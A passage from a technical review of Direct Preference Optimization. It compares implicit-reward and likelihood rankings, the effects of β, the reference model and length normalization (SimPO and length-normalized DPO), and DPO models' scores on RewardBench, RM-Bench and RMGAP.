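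This experiment is stronger evidence of conflict between the two rankings than the released models' scores, which include no implicit rewards. But its margins are averages over groups of pairs, so they don't show how often reward and likelihood disagree on individual pairs. Meng and colleagues came closer to measuring this on UltraFeedback's training pairs. Among the pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half had a lower average log-likelihood for the preferred response. They averaged log-likelihood per token, so the result can't be explained by longer responses having lower total probability.

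### How much of the result is length

Length accounts for much of the unnormalized result. Chen, Malladi and colleagues list some of the HH-RLHF pairs that are hardest for Pythia 2.8B to reorder. In one, a user asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a provider, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability is 457.6 higher for the short reply. With β at 0.1, the reward margin would have to exceed 45 to reverse the order, but the loss is already down to 0.007 at a margin of 5.

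A model can behave well without giving the preferred response the higher likelihood. Suppose it writes a long, helpful answer 99 per cent of the time, with that probability spread equally over a million wordings, and writes "You're welcome." the remaining 1 per cent. The short reply is then about 10,000 times more likely than any particular long one. If a rater prefers one of those long answers to the short reply, the model ranks the pair incorrectly even though it almost always does what the rater wanted. This happens because the ranking compares the total likelihoods of two exact texts, while people's preferences are usually about kinds of answer.

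The similarity of the scores across models suggests the same thing. On the Stanford Human Preferences test split, unnormalized accuracy ranged only from 23.1 to 24.8 per cent across all 14 models, and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, scored 23.9. On HH-RLHF's test split, the range was 45.5 to 46.7 per cent. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to score so similarly if the metric depended mainly on how well they distinguish good responses from bad ones. It is more likely that the scores are similar because the models all tend to give longer texts lower probability.

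Normalized scores vary more but also depend heavily on which pairs are in the sample. All 14 models scored 12 to 17 points higher on the Stanford dataset's training split than on its test split. GPT-2 is older than the dataset, so having seen the training examples can't explain its gap. It is therefore risky to read much into any single accuracy. Comparing the same model on the same pairs before and after DPO is safer because the response lengths don't change. In those comparisons, the released models' accuracy barely changed.

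The VPN pair also shows that the implicit reward and the likelihood do not conflict on every misranked pair. Its DPO loss, averaged over three runs, was 3.05. A loss above 0.693 means a negative margin, so in at least one run training had moved the pair towards the rejected reply. In any such run, the implicit reward and the likelihood both favoured the rejected reply, contrary to the label. The averaged losses on the other two examples of hard pairs, 2.2 and 0.95, were also above 0.693.

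### Noisy labels and unfamiliar text

Some of the labels that models fail to match are probably wrong, or at least unrepresentative, since HH-RLHF records one person's choice for each pair. In the DPO summarization experiments, people agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time. If HH-RLHF's raters agreed just as often and split in the same proportion on every pair, a model that always ranked the majority's choice higher would match about 77 per cent of individual labels. The tuned models' normalized scores were far lower, at 51 to 52.5 per cent. On the same assumptions, it might be right to leave about a quarter of the pairs that the reference model misranked in their original order, but more than nine-tenths stayed that way. AlpacaFarm's four votes per pair should reduce the noise, but the scores there were only slightly better.

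Most of the responses also came from people or other models rather than the policy being tested. HH-RLHF's came from several of Anthropic's early models, UltraFeedback's from a varied pool of models, and the Stanford dataset's from Reddit users. A policy may give both responses in such a pair a tiny probability, and which one gets the higher probability can then depend on which is phrased more like the policy's own output. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train several pretrained models on the preferred responses, accuracy didn't rise significantly. They weren't surprised, because a model that sees only preferred responses learns nothing about how they differ from rejected ones.

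Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), who propose another variant of DPO called AMaPO, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested them on the best and worst response to each prompt. When the prompts were new but the responses came from the same pool of models as in training, accuracy was 83 per cent for Mistral and 76 per cent for Llama. When the responses also came from new models, accuracy fell to 67 per cent for Mistral and 60 per cent for Llama.

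These scores are much higher than the ones in the 2024 study, probably in large part because choosing between the best and worst of several responses is far easier than putting four in exact order. The metric may differ too. Deng and colleagues define accuracy by the policy's likelihood, but they don't specify whether their published scores subtract the reference model's likelihood. If they do, the scores are reward accuracies. They also give no scores for the models before DPO, so we can't tell from their results how many pairs training corrected.

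Their DPO models did much worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their correctness. Four models averaged 53 to 56 per cent accuracy. They ranked about 90 per cent of pairs correctly when the preferred response also had the better style, but only 13 to 19 per cent when it had the worse style. Accuracy can therefore average near chance even when a model's rankings are far from random and mostly follow style.

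### Whether the result holds for newer models

Chen, Malladi and colleagues list using only one training dataset as a limitation of their flip experiment. They expect the result to hold on other datasets because the algebra also holds there, but it only shows that large reference gaps are hard to reverse. How many pairs have large gaps depends on the dataset and the reference model. HH-RLHF's mixture of very short and very long replies may make it an unusually hard case. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained for a single pass with one value of β.

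Later work has built on the finding more than tested it. Liu, Yu and colleagues took it as a reason to stop emphasizing pairs that DPO struggles with. Their variant, which gives those pairs less weight, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2 to 54.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 20.6 to 22.5 per cent for Mistral 7B. Giving the difficult pairs more weight did worse than ordinary DPO. But the two settings weren't equally strong, because the exponent that controls the emphasis was 1 when emphasizing difficult pairs and 0.05 when emphasizing easy ones.

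*FocalPO* also describes the 2024 study's result as a failure to correct rankings that the implicit reward model got wrong before training. That can't be right, because before training the implicit reward is zero for every response, so it doesn't rank them. The 2024 study measured likelihoods, while *FocalPO* sorts pairs by their reward margin. Its results are therefore evidence about which pairs are worth learning from, but they don't test how many likelihood rankings DPO corrects.

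No published study appears to repeat the flip experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. *AMaPO*, the nearest later measurement, uses the older Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Deng and colleagues name models of 70 billion parameters and more as a next step. A stronger reference model might start with fewer large errors, leaving DPO less to correct, but the pretrained models in the 2024 study provide little evidence of this. On AlpacaFarm, normalized accuracy was 50.2 per cent for GPT-2 and 53.6 per cent for Gemma 7B.

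## What happens when the reference model's influence is weakened or removed

A smaller β lets training override more of the reference model's preference between two responses, so the implicit reward and the likelihood should rank pairs more similarly. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately each ranked the same held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using models trained at five values of β.

They started from Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran DPO for three passes through UltraFeedback. The preferred response in each pair had the highest GPT-4 score of four candidates, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the other three. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They tested the models' responses with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares them with its own, and reported win rates corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

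| Model | β | Reward accuracy | Likelihood accuracy | Difference | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | before DPO | – | 43.5% | – | 7.57 |
| | 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 22.3 | 14.03 |
| | 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 23.1 | 13.29 |
| | 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 20.2 | 16.06 |
| | 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 14.6 | 16.25 |
| | 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 6.2 | 12.36 |
| Tülu 2 7B | before DPO | – | 43.9% | – | 8.50 |
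| | 0.1 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 31.1 | 9.38 |
| | 0.05 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 29.5 | 9.96 |
| | 0.02 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 23.0 | 10.46 |
| | 0.01 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 15.3 | 7.86 |
| | 0.005 | 75.0% | 68.0% | 7.0 | degenerate |

As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, likelihood accuracy rose by more than 20 points in both models. Reward accuracy changed much less, rising by 5 points for Mistral and falling by 2 for Tülu. This fits the algebra, because reward accuracy depends on the direction of each shift, not its size. At β = 0.1, the value used for the original Tülu 2 DPO model, training had shifted 77 per cent of Tülu's pairs in the right direction but left more than half of them in the wrong order.

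### What two accuracies imply about agreement

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the two rankings agreed, but their figures put limits on it. Let a be the share of pairs that only the reward ranks correctly and b the share that only the likelihood ranks correctly. Pairs that both rank correctly count towards both accuracies, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

reward accuracy − likelihood accuracy = a − b

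Ignoring ties, the rankings disagree on a + b of the pairs, which is at least the difference between a and b. For Tülu, the rankings therefore disagreed on at least 31 per cent of pairs at β = 0.1 and at least 7 per cent at β = 0.005.

Disagreement also has an upper limit, the sum of the two error rates, because one ranking must be wrong whenever they disagree. For Tülu, the possible range is 31 to 76.5 per cent at β = 0.1 and 7 to 57 per cent at β = 0.005. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies alone don't prove that disagreement fell. It very probably did, since a similar reward margin at a smaller β means a larger shift in log-probability, but only a pair-by-pair count could confirm it.

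Counting conflicts pair by pair can give a much higher figure than the difference between two accuracies, because conflicts in opposite directions cancel out in the difference. For example, Meng and colleagues found conflicts in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. If the reward ranked 80 per cent of all pairs correctly, those conflicts alone would make up nearly 40 per cent of the total.

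### Output quality peaks before the rankings converge

Likelihood accuracy was a poor guide to what the models wrote, since the smallest β gave the highest accuracy but not the best output. Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at β = 0.01 and fell by almost 4 points as β shrank further, while its likelihood accuracy rose by another 10 points. Tülu's score peaked at β = 0.02. At 0.01, its likelihoods ranked 60.5 per cent of pairs correctly, up from 43.9 per cent before DPO, but its score was lower than before DPO. At 0.005, its likelihoods ranked 68 per cent of pairs correctly, but its output was too degenerate to score.

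A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001. Its scores were erratic in between, and the paper gives no accuracies for it. These look like single training runs, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain, though Tülu's collapse is much harder to attribute to noise.

Changes to individual tokens seem to be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues averaged the change in each token's log-probability and found that a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest, especially at low β. A change of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. The token that ends a response was the most strongly suppressed of the common tokens, and models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer responses. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to a few tokens. A likelihood ranking can hide the same problem because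 it adds up the log-probabilities of hundreds of tokens in existing text. When the model generates text, one token with a badly distorted probability can disrupt everything after it.

Instead of weakening the reference model's influence, developers can escape its mistakes by replacing it with a more capable model. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference, Mistral's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, and the best β rose a hundredfold to 1. So a low β may help mainly because the usual reference is the same model that developers are trying to improve.

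A stronger reference model doesn't always help, though. The same reference made Tülu worse than it was before DPO, and the output was degenerate at every β of 0.1 or below. Llama 3 70B Instruct raised Tülu's best score slightly, to 11.17, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own starting model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference has to resemble the model in training, since each model did best with a reference from its own family.

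Other methods update the reference model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which a moving reference gave better results than a fixed one. This complicates the implicit reward, because a comparison with the latest reference covers only the most recent stretch of training. If π₀ is the original model, π₁ the updated reference and π₂ the final policy, then

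log(π₂ / π₀) = log(π₂ / π₁) + log(π₁ / π₀)

and the two terms on the right can rank a pair of responses differently. Anyone who wants to know what the whole of training changed needs the original model.

### Using the likelihood itself as the reward

The conflict disappears if training uses β log π(y | x) as the reward, with no reference model. The reward is then a constant times the log-likelihood, so the two rank every pair the same way.

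Mathematically, this amounts to using a reference model that gives every possible response the same probability. The KL penalty then becomes, apart from a constant, a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this objective is

π\*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the earlier toy case, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the three responses get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The response with the lowest reward no longer gets extra probability from having been the most probable at the start.

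But an ordinary reference model also keeps nonsense improbable. Suppose there are also a million nonsensical responses, each with a reward of −5. Each has a weight of only e^(−5), or 0.0067, but without the reference model they would together take 99.8 per cent of the optimal policy's probability. Under DPO's objective, the nonsense would stay negligible if the reference model gave it a combined probability of one in a million. Real training without a reference model doesn't produce this result, presumably because it starts from a competent model and makes limited changes. The starting point then partly replaces the penalty.

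Liu and colleagues compared three rewards on Mistral 7B, each at its best β. One kept a reference model but used it to compute the probability of the response without the prompt.

| Reward used in training | Best β | Likelihood accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 43.5% | 7.57 | 205 |
| DPO's log-ratio | 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 | 359 |
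| Log-ratio, reference computed without the prompt | 0.01 | 60.2% | 13.63 | 389 |
| Log-likelihood, no reference | 100 | 69.7% | 12.84 | 745 |

The likelihood-only objective had the highest likelihood accuracy and the lowest score of the three, and its responses were about twice as long as DPO's. When asked for a Somali flatbread recipe, the model added a list of toppings and then a second list of popular combinations. DPO at β = 0.005 had come close to the likelihood-only objective on both measures, with a likelihood accuracy of 70.4 per cent and a score of 12.36. These two quite different ways of bringing the likelihoods into line with the labels therefore lowered Mistral's output quality by a similar amount.

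The best β, 100, is surprisingly large compared with DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy prevents degeneration. A related explanation is that a large β limits how far the policy moves, even with no reference model in the formula. At β = 100, a log-probability lead of only 0.05 gives a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so a pair has little further effect on training once its preferred response is slightly ahead.

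Meng and colleagues attribute the extra length to training on total log-likelihoods. When the preferred response is longer, this training has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to rank it above the shorter one. DPO's ratio reduces the need for this inflation.

### SimPO's length-normalized reward

SimPO keeps the likelihood as the reward but divides it by the number of tokens:

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y | x)

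Its loss also includes a target margin, γ, by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

−log σ( r_SimPO(x, y_w) − r_SimPO(x, y_l) − γ )

DPO's loss has the same form as SimPO's, except that it has no length normalization and each pair has its own target, equal to β times the reference model's gap. In the earlier example, that gap was −20 and β was 0.1, so DPO's target is −2. SimPO uses the same positive target for every pair, whichever response the starting model preferred.

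*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that SimPO's reward ranking aligns with the likelihood ranking at generation time, while DPO's often doesn't. This alignment holds by definition for the average log-likelihood per token, but not for the total, which governs ordinary sampling.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO in four settings. The two "base" settings started with models fine-tuned on a public dataset and trained them on UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs. The two "instruct" settings started with released chat models, which generated five responses per prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and worst as the pair. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems on which a judge compares each answer with GPT-4's.

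| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO scored higher in every comparison, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Its reward also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and Meng and colleagues attribute the better output to the better ranking.

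The other SimPO experiments make that explanation doubtful. Without length normalization, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 11.9 for the base version of Mistral and 19.1 for the instruct version, well below DPO in both cases, and the output became long and repetitive. Yet the reward in that variant still matched a ranking by likelihood, using the total instead of the average. Setting the target margin γ to zero gave scores of 16.8 and 30.9, still ahead of DPO, but the base model lost almost three-quarters of its advantage over DPO.

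Varying SimPO's target reward margin, γ, gives the clearest evidence against treating likelihood accuracy as a measure of output quality. In SimPO, reward accuracy equals length-normalized likelihood accuracy. This accuracy kept rising on held-out pairs as γ increased, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Larger values of γ also lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the true reward and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated.

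SimPO does not explicitly prevent a policy from reaching a low loss while its writing gets worse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but saw no collapse when they tuned the method properly. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of language models.

### Separating the reference model from length

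SimPO differs from DPO in its treatment of length, its target margin and its lack of a reference model, so its higher scores don't show that removing the reference model helped. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests both methods on Mistral 7B after cutting the two responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. Total and average log-probabilities then rank the two responses the same way, which leaves the reference model and the target margin as the main differences between the methods.

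With the original responses, DPO scored 12.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO scored 20.0, but with responses of equal length they scored 24.7 and 24.2. Cutting each response to a fixed percentage of its own length helped DPO much less and didn't help SimPO at all, so the gain came from equal length and not just from shorter text. Once the lengths matched, DPO's reference model did not put it at a disadvantage, which suggests that most of SimPO's advantage in this setting came from handling length better.

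Another option is to keep the reference model and divide DPO's log-ratio by the response's length. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and this length-normalized DPO on an early version of its model. It reports that only length-normalized DPO did better overall than the starting checkpoint, so the final models were trained with it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) followed *Tulu 3*'s recommendation for six more open models.

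Most of those six used β = 5. Because the log-ratio is divided by response length, this is equivalent to a β of 0.01 on the total log-ratio for a 500-token response, which is within the usual range for ordinary DPO.

Length-normalized DPO also changes which implicit reward is relevant. Applying the standard formula to a model trained this way may rank responses differently from the reward that training optimized. In the earlier example, the 200-token response had the larger total gain, but the 100-token response had the larger gain per token.

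*SimPER* (2025) proposes a method with length normalization and no reference model. Adding one usually lowered the method's scores on standard benchmarks, but both base models tested had exceptions, including instruction-following for Mistral 7B and mathematics for Llama 3 8B. Removing length normalization also lowered most scores.

Length normalization can also hurt. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tested it in a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others, and scores fell significantly on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 graded questions. According to the paper, dividing by length effectively reduces β. A comparison that adds normalization without retuning β therefore changes two things at once, and readers can easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

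### Whether the choice of reward matters

Tuning may explain some of SimPO's lead over DPO. Meng and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) also used UltraFeedback but tried lower values. They found that DPO did best with β at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B.

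They compared eight methods after giving each one the same supervised fine-tuning stage and its own search over β and learning rates. One of the differences they examined was the score that each method optimizes. DPO and several others use the log-ratio to a reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses

log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the length-normalized likelihood. This score always rises with p, so it ranks responses exactly as the length-normalized likelihood does. Comparing ORPO with DPO therefore tests whether a reward that matches the likelihood ranking produces better output than one that may conflict with it.

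It made little consistent difference. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0, ORPO 20.9 and SimPO 21.5, with uncertainty of about two points either way on each. On summaries of Reddit posts by a 3-billion-parameter model, all three had win rates of 90 to 92 per cent. In mathematics, where the benchmarks check answers directly and need no judge, DPO came out slightly ahead of SimPO. Average success rates across six benchmarks were as follows:

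| Model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 29.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 31.5% |

Whether the loss compared the two responses mattered more. DPO, ORPO and SimPO depend only on the difference between the two scores. Other methods push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every method that compared the responses beat all the others on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues think pushing the scores separately wastes some of the model's capacity on changing the average score for a prompt, which doesn't affect the order of its responses.

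The best β for DPO also depended on the task. It was between 0.003 and 0.01 on UltraFeedback, but 0.05 for the larger mathematics model and 0.1 for the smaller one. If the pattern in Liu's sweep holds elsewhere, two well-tuned DPO models could differ greatly in how closely their implicit rewards match their likelihoods. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't measure either accuracy on their language models, so their results can't confirm this.

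A reference model was most useful when the starting model had seen little fine-tuning data. With 1 to 5 per cent of the usual examples, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the other methods. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weak reference model mainly hinders training, although even a weak one may help indicate which text is fluent.

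## How DPO models score on reward-model benchmarks

Developers test reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse. They can test a DPO model the same way because its implicit reward also gives each response a score. Many of the published figures on implicit rewards come from these benchmarks, and readers can easily mistake a high benchmark score for a description of the model's behaviour.

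To score a DPO model, the evaluator appends the first response to the prompt, runs the text through the policy and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. This takes one forward pass, and the model generates nothing. The evaluator then does the same with the reference model and subtracts its total from the policy's to get the log-ratio. The evaluator repeats both passes for the other response, and the model gets the item right if the better response has the higher log-ratio. The evaluator doesn't need to know β, because β doesn't affect which log-ratio is larger.

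In the earlier example, the log-ratios are 8 for the preferred response and −7 for the rejected one, so the policy gets the item right. An evaluator who left out the reference model would compare the policy's log-probabilities, −112 for the preferred response and −107 for the rejected one, and mark the item wrong.

### RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first large reward-model benchmark, and tested more than 80 models on it. Its Chat section contains ordinary requests with one clearly stronger answer. Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but address a slightly different request. Safety tests whether the model ranks refusals above harmful replies, and helpful replies above needless refusals. Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with flawed versions. A fifth section,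 Prior Sets, draws on older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the Stanford Human Preferences data and OpenAI's summary comparisons. It counts half as much as each of the other sections in the overall score. Random guessing scores 50 per cent in every section.

| Model | Type of reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
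| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling RM 34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | DPO | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

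Outside Prior Sets, the better DPO models scored about as well as many explicit reward models, though not as well as the best. Qwen 1.5 14B scored higher on Chat Hard than every explicit model in the table except ArmoRM, but it scored close to chance on Chat, the easiest section for most models. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models varied more than explicit ones. Small changes in training data could change scores a lot. Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback pairs, but alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and beta scored 61.0.

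On Prior Sets, the explicit reward models in the table scored 71 to 75 per cent, while the DPO models scored near or below chance. StableLM scored 77.4 overall, below RM-Mistral's 79.3, but it would lead by 81.0 to 79.8 on the other four sections alone.

Some explicit reward models had an advantage because their developers trained them on the training portions of these older datasets. That can't fully explain the gap, since Lambert and colleagues note that the Starling models had no such training. Noisy labels can't explain it either, because every model was scored against the same labels. Chen, Malladi and colleagues had found that ranking responses by their likelihood under Zephyr and a smaller Tülu 2 also matched human preferences at rates near or below chance on Anthropic's dialogues and the Stanford data. On older human-labelled data, then, neither implicit reward nor likelihood seems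 to be a good predictor of which response people preferred.

### Scores without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues also scored DPO models without their reference models, using only the policy's probability of each response. Their table lists 14 models, although its caption mentions ten. The averages below cover the four main sections, and the last four columns give the change in points from removing the reference model.

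| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
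| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

All 14 averages fell, by 4.5 to 18 points. (The averages with a reference are up to about 4 points higher than the paper's main results imply, probably because they come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they are best compared only with each other.)

The "without" column effectively reports likelihood accuracy. The paper mentions that evaluators could normalize this score for length but doesn't specify whether the table does so. Either way, the two columns come from ranking the same pairs by reward and by likelihood, so the table is indirect evidence of how often the two rankings conflict.

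As with the results at different values of β, the difference between the two accuracies is a lower limit on disagreement. For Nous Hermes, the two rankings must disagree on pairs that carry at least 48.7 per cent of the Safety score's weight. The overall averages understate disagreement because gains in one section offset losses in another. Qwen 1.5 7B has the smallest overall drop, 4.5 points, but the average absolute change across its sections is 24 points. Its two rankings therefore disagree on at least 24 per cent of the benchmark. This lower limit is the highest of any model in the table, and the lowest is about 11 per cent, for Zephyr Gemma.

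Length probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Ranking by total likelihood favours short texts, but Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that preferred responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. An exception may be 250 of the 740 Safety pairs, where the preferred response answers a harmless question and the rejected one refuses, because refusals tend to be short.

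Reasoning is the only section where the likelihood matched or beat the reward. Eleven of the 14 models scored higher without the reference model, and the other three lost at most 1.6 points. Many of these pairs are two versions of the same program that differ by a token or two, so length hardly matters. A model trained on a lot of code will often assign the bug a lower probability than the correct token, and it could do so before any preference training. The log-ratio subtracts the reference model's contribution and leaves only what preference training changed.

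### Scores with the wrong reference model

Lambert and colleagues also tried using a similar model from a different base as the reference. They give no figures, but report that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, which is worse than the averages of 60 to 67 per cent with no reference.

The algebra suggests why. With a wrong reference π_wrong, the log-ratio becomes

log(π / π_wrong) = log(π / π_ref) + log(π_ref / π_wrong)

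The first term is the change made by training. The second compares two models whose training was unrelated, and over a few hundred tokens it can easily be the larger of the two. In the running example, training shifted the gap between the responses by 15. If the wrong model gave both responses the same probability, the log-ratios would differ by −5 instead of +15, and the reward would favour the rejected response. A likelihood ranking still uses the policy's general knowledge of language and code, whereas a wrong reference subtracts much of that knowledge and adds the quirks of another model.

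Evaluators can't always choose the right reference model, because some developers don't document whether DPO started from the pretrained model or from a fine-tuned version of it. Lambert and colleagues cite Mixtral and the Qwen chat models, whose documentation mentions only that the developers used DPO. If an evaluator uses the pretrained model when DPO started from a fine-tuned one, the log-ratio includes the effects of instruction training as well as preference training. This might be why Qwen's Chat scores were so low with a reference and much higher without one, though nobody seems to have checked.

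### RM-Bench and the effect of style

RewardBench often pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing a strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that shortcut in *RM-Bench*. In most of their pairs, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response. They produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, across about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code.

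Three of the nine comparisons are "easy", because the correct response is more elaborate in style. Three are "normal", with matching styles, and three are "hard", because the incorrect response is more elaborate. A model that always chose the longer response would get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong, and a model that always chose the shorter response would do the reverse. Either model would average about 50 per cent.

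The highest average was 70.1 per cent, for an explicit reward model called Skywork-Reward, which scored only 46.6 per cent on hard comparisons. The two best DPO models, SOLAR 10.7B (64.8 per cent on average) and Tülu 2 13B (63.8), ranked behind 13 explicit ones. Tülu did better on easy comparisons (86.9 per cent) than on hard ones (37.7), whereas SOLAR did better on hard comparisons (69.4) than on easy ones (57.5), so DPO evidently doesn't produce one characteristic style bias.

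Those models differ in size, starting point and training data. For a closer comparison, the researchers used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 2.5 series, pairing DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data.

| Training data | DPO with reference | Explicit reward model | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
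| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The DPO models led on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. The leads are modest and all the scores are fairly low, but chance is a less likely explanation because the leads are consistent. The comparison includes only overall averages, so we can't tell whether the DPO models were better at ignoring style or at spotting errors when the styles matched.

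Liu, Yao and colleagues suspect that the reference model gave DPO its advantage, because DPO's accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points without it. The drop shows that the DPO score depends on the reference model, but it doesn't explain why DPO with the reference model beat the explicit reward model, which never used one.

Without the reference model, the four DPO models averaged 50.1 per cent on RM-Bench, almost exactly what a preference based only on length would produce. Total likelihood depends strongly on length, and RM-Bench is designed so that favouring shorter or longer responses does not raise the average score. The RewardBench scores without a reference may have been higher partly because the preferred responses there were more often the shorter ones.

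### RMGAP and the fit between prompt and response

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), produced a much less favourable result for DPO. It tests whether reward models adjust their rankings when users want different things. Each of its 1,097 items contains four acceptable responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. Each item also has four prompts, each describing a situation that suits one of the responses, and two paraphrases of each prompt. In the item on the meaning of "armed robbery", for instance, one prompt asks for a definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

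Pairwise accuracy compares the suitable response with each of the other three, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Best-of-N accuracy requires the suitable response to rank first of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Score used | Pairwise | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | Explicit reward | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Explicit reward | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Likelihood, early tokens weighted most | 61.3 | 37.2 |
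| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit reward | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit reward | 54.5 | 29.9 |

Skywork's 14.6-point lead over Tülu 3 DPO in pairwise accuracy overstates the difference between explicit and implicit rewards, since the two differ in base model and training. Tülu 3 8B RM is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model as Tülu 3 DPO. It leads by 7.3 points in pairwise accuracy and by 8.2 points in choosing the best of four, roughly half of Skywork's lead in each case.

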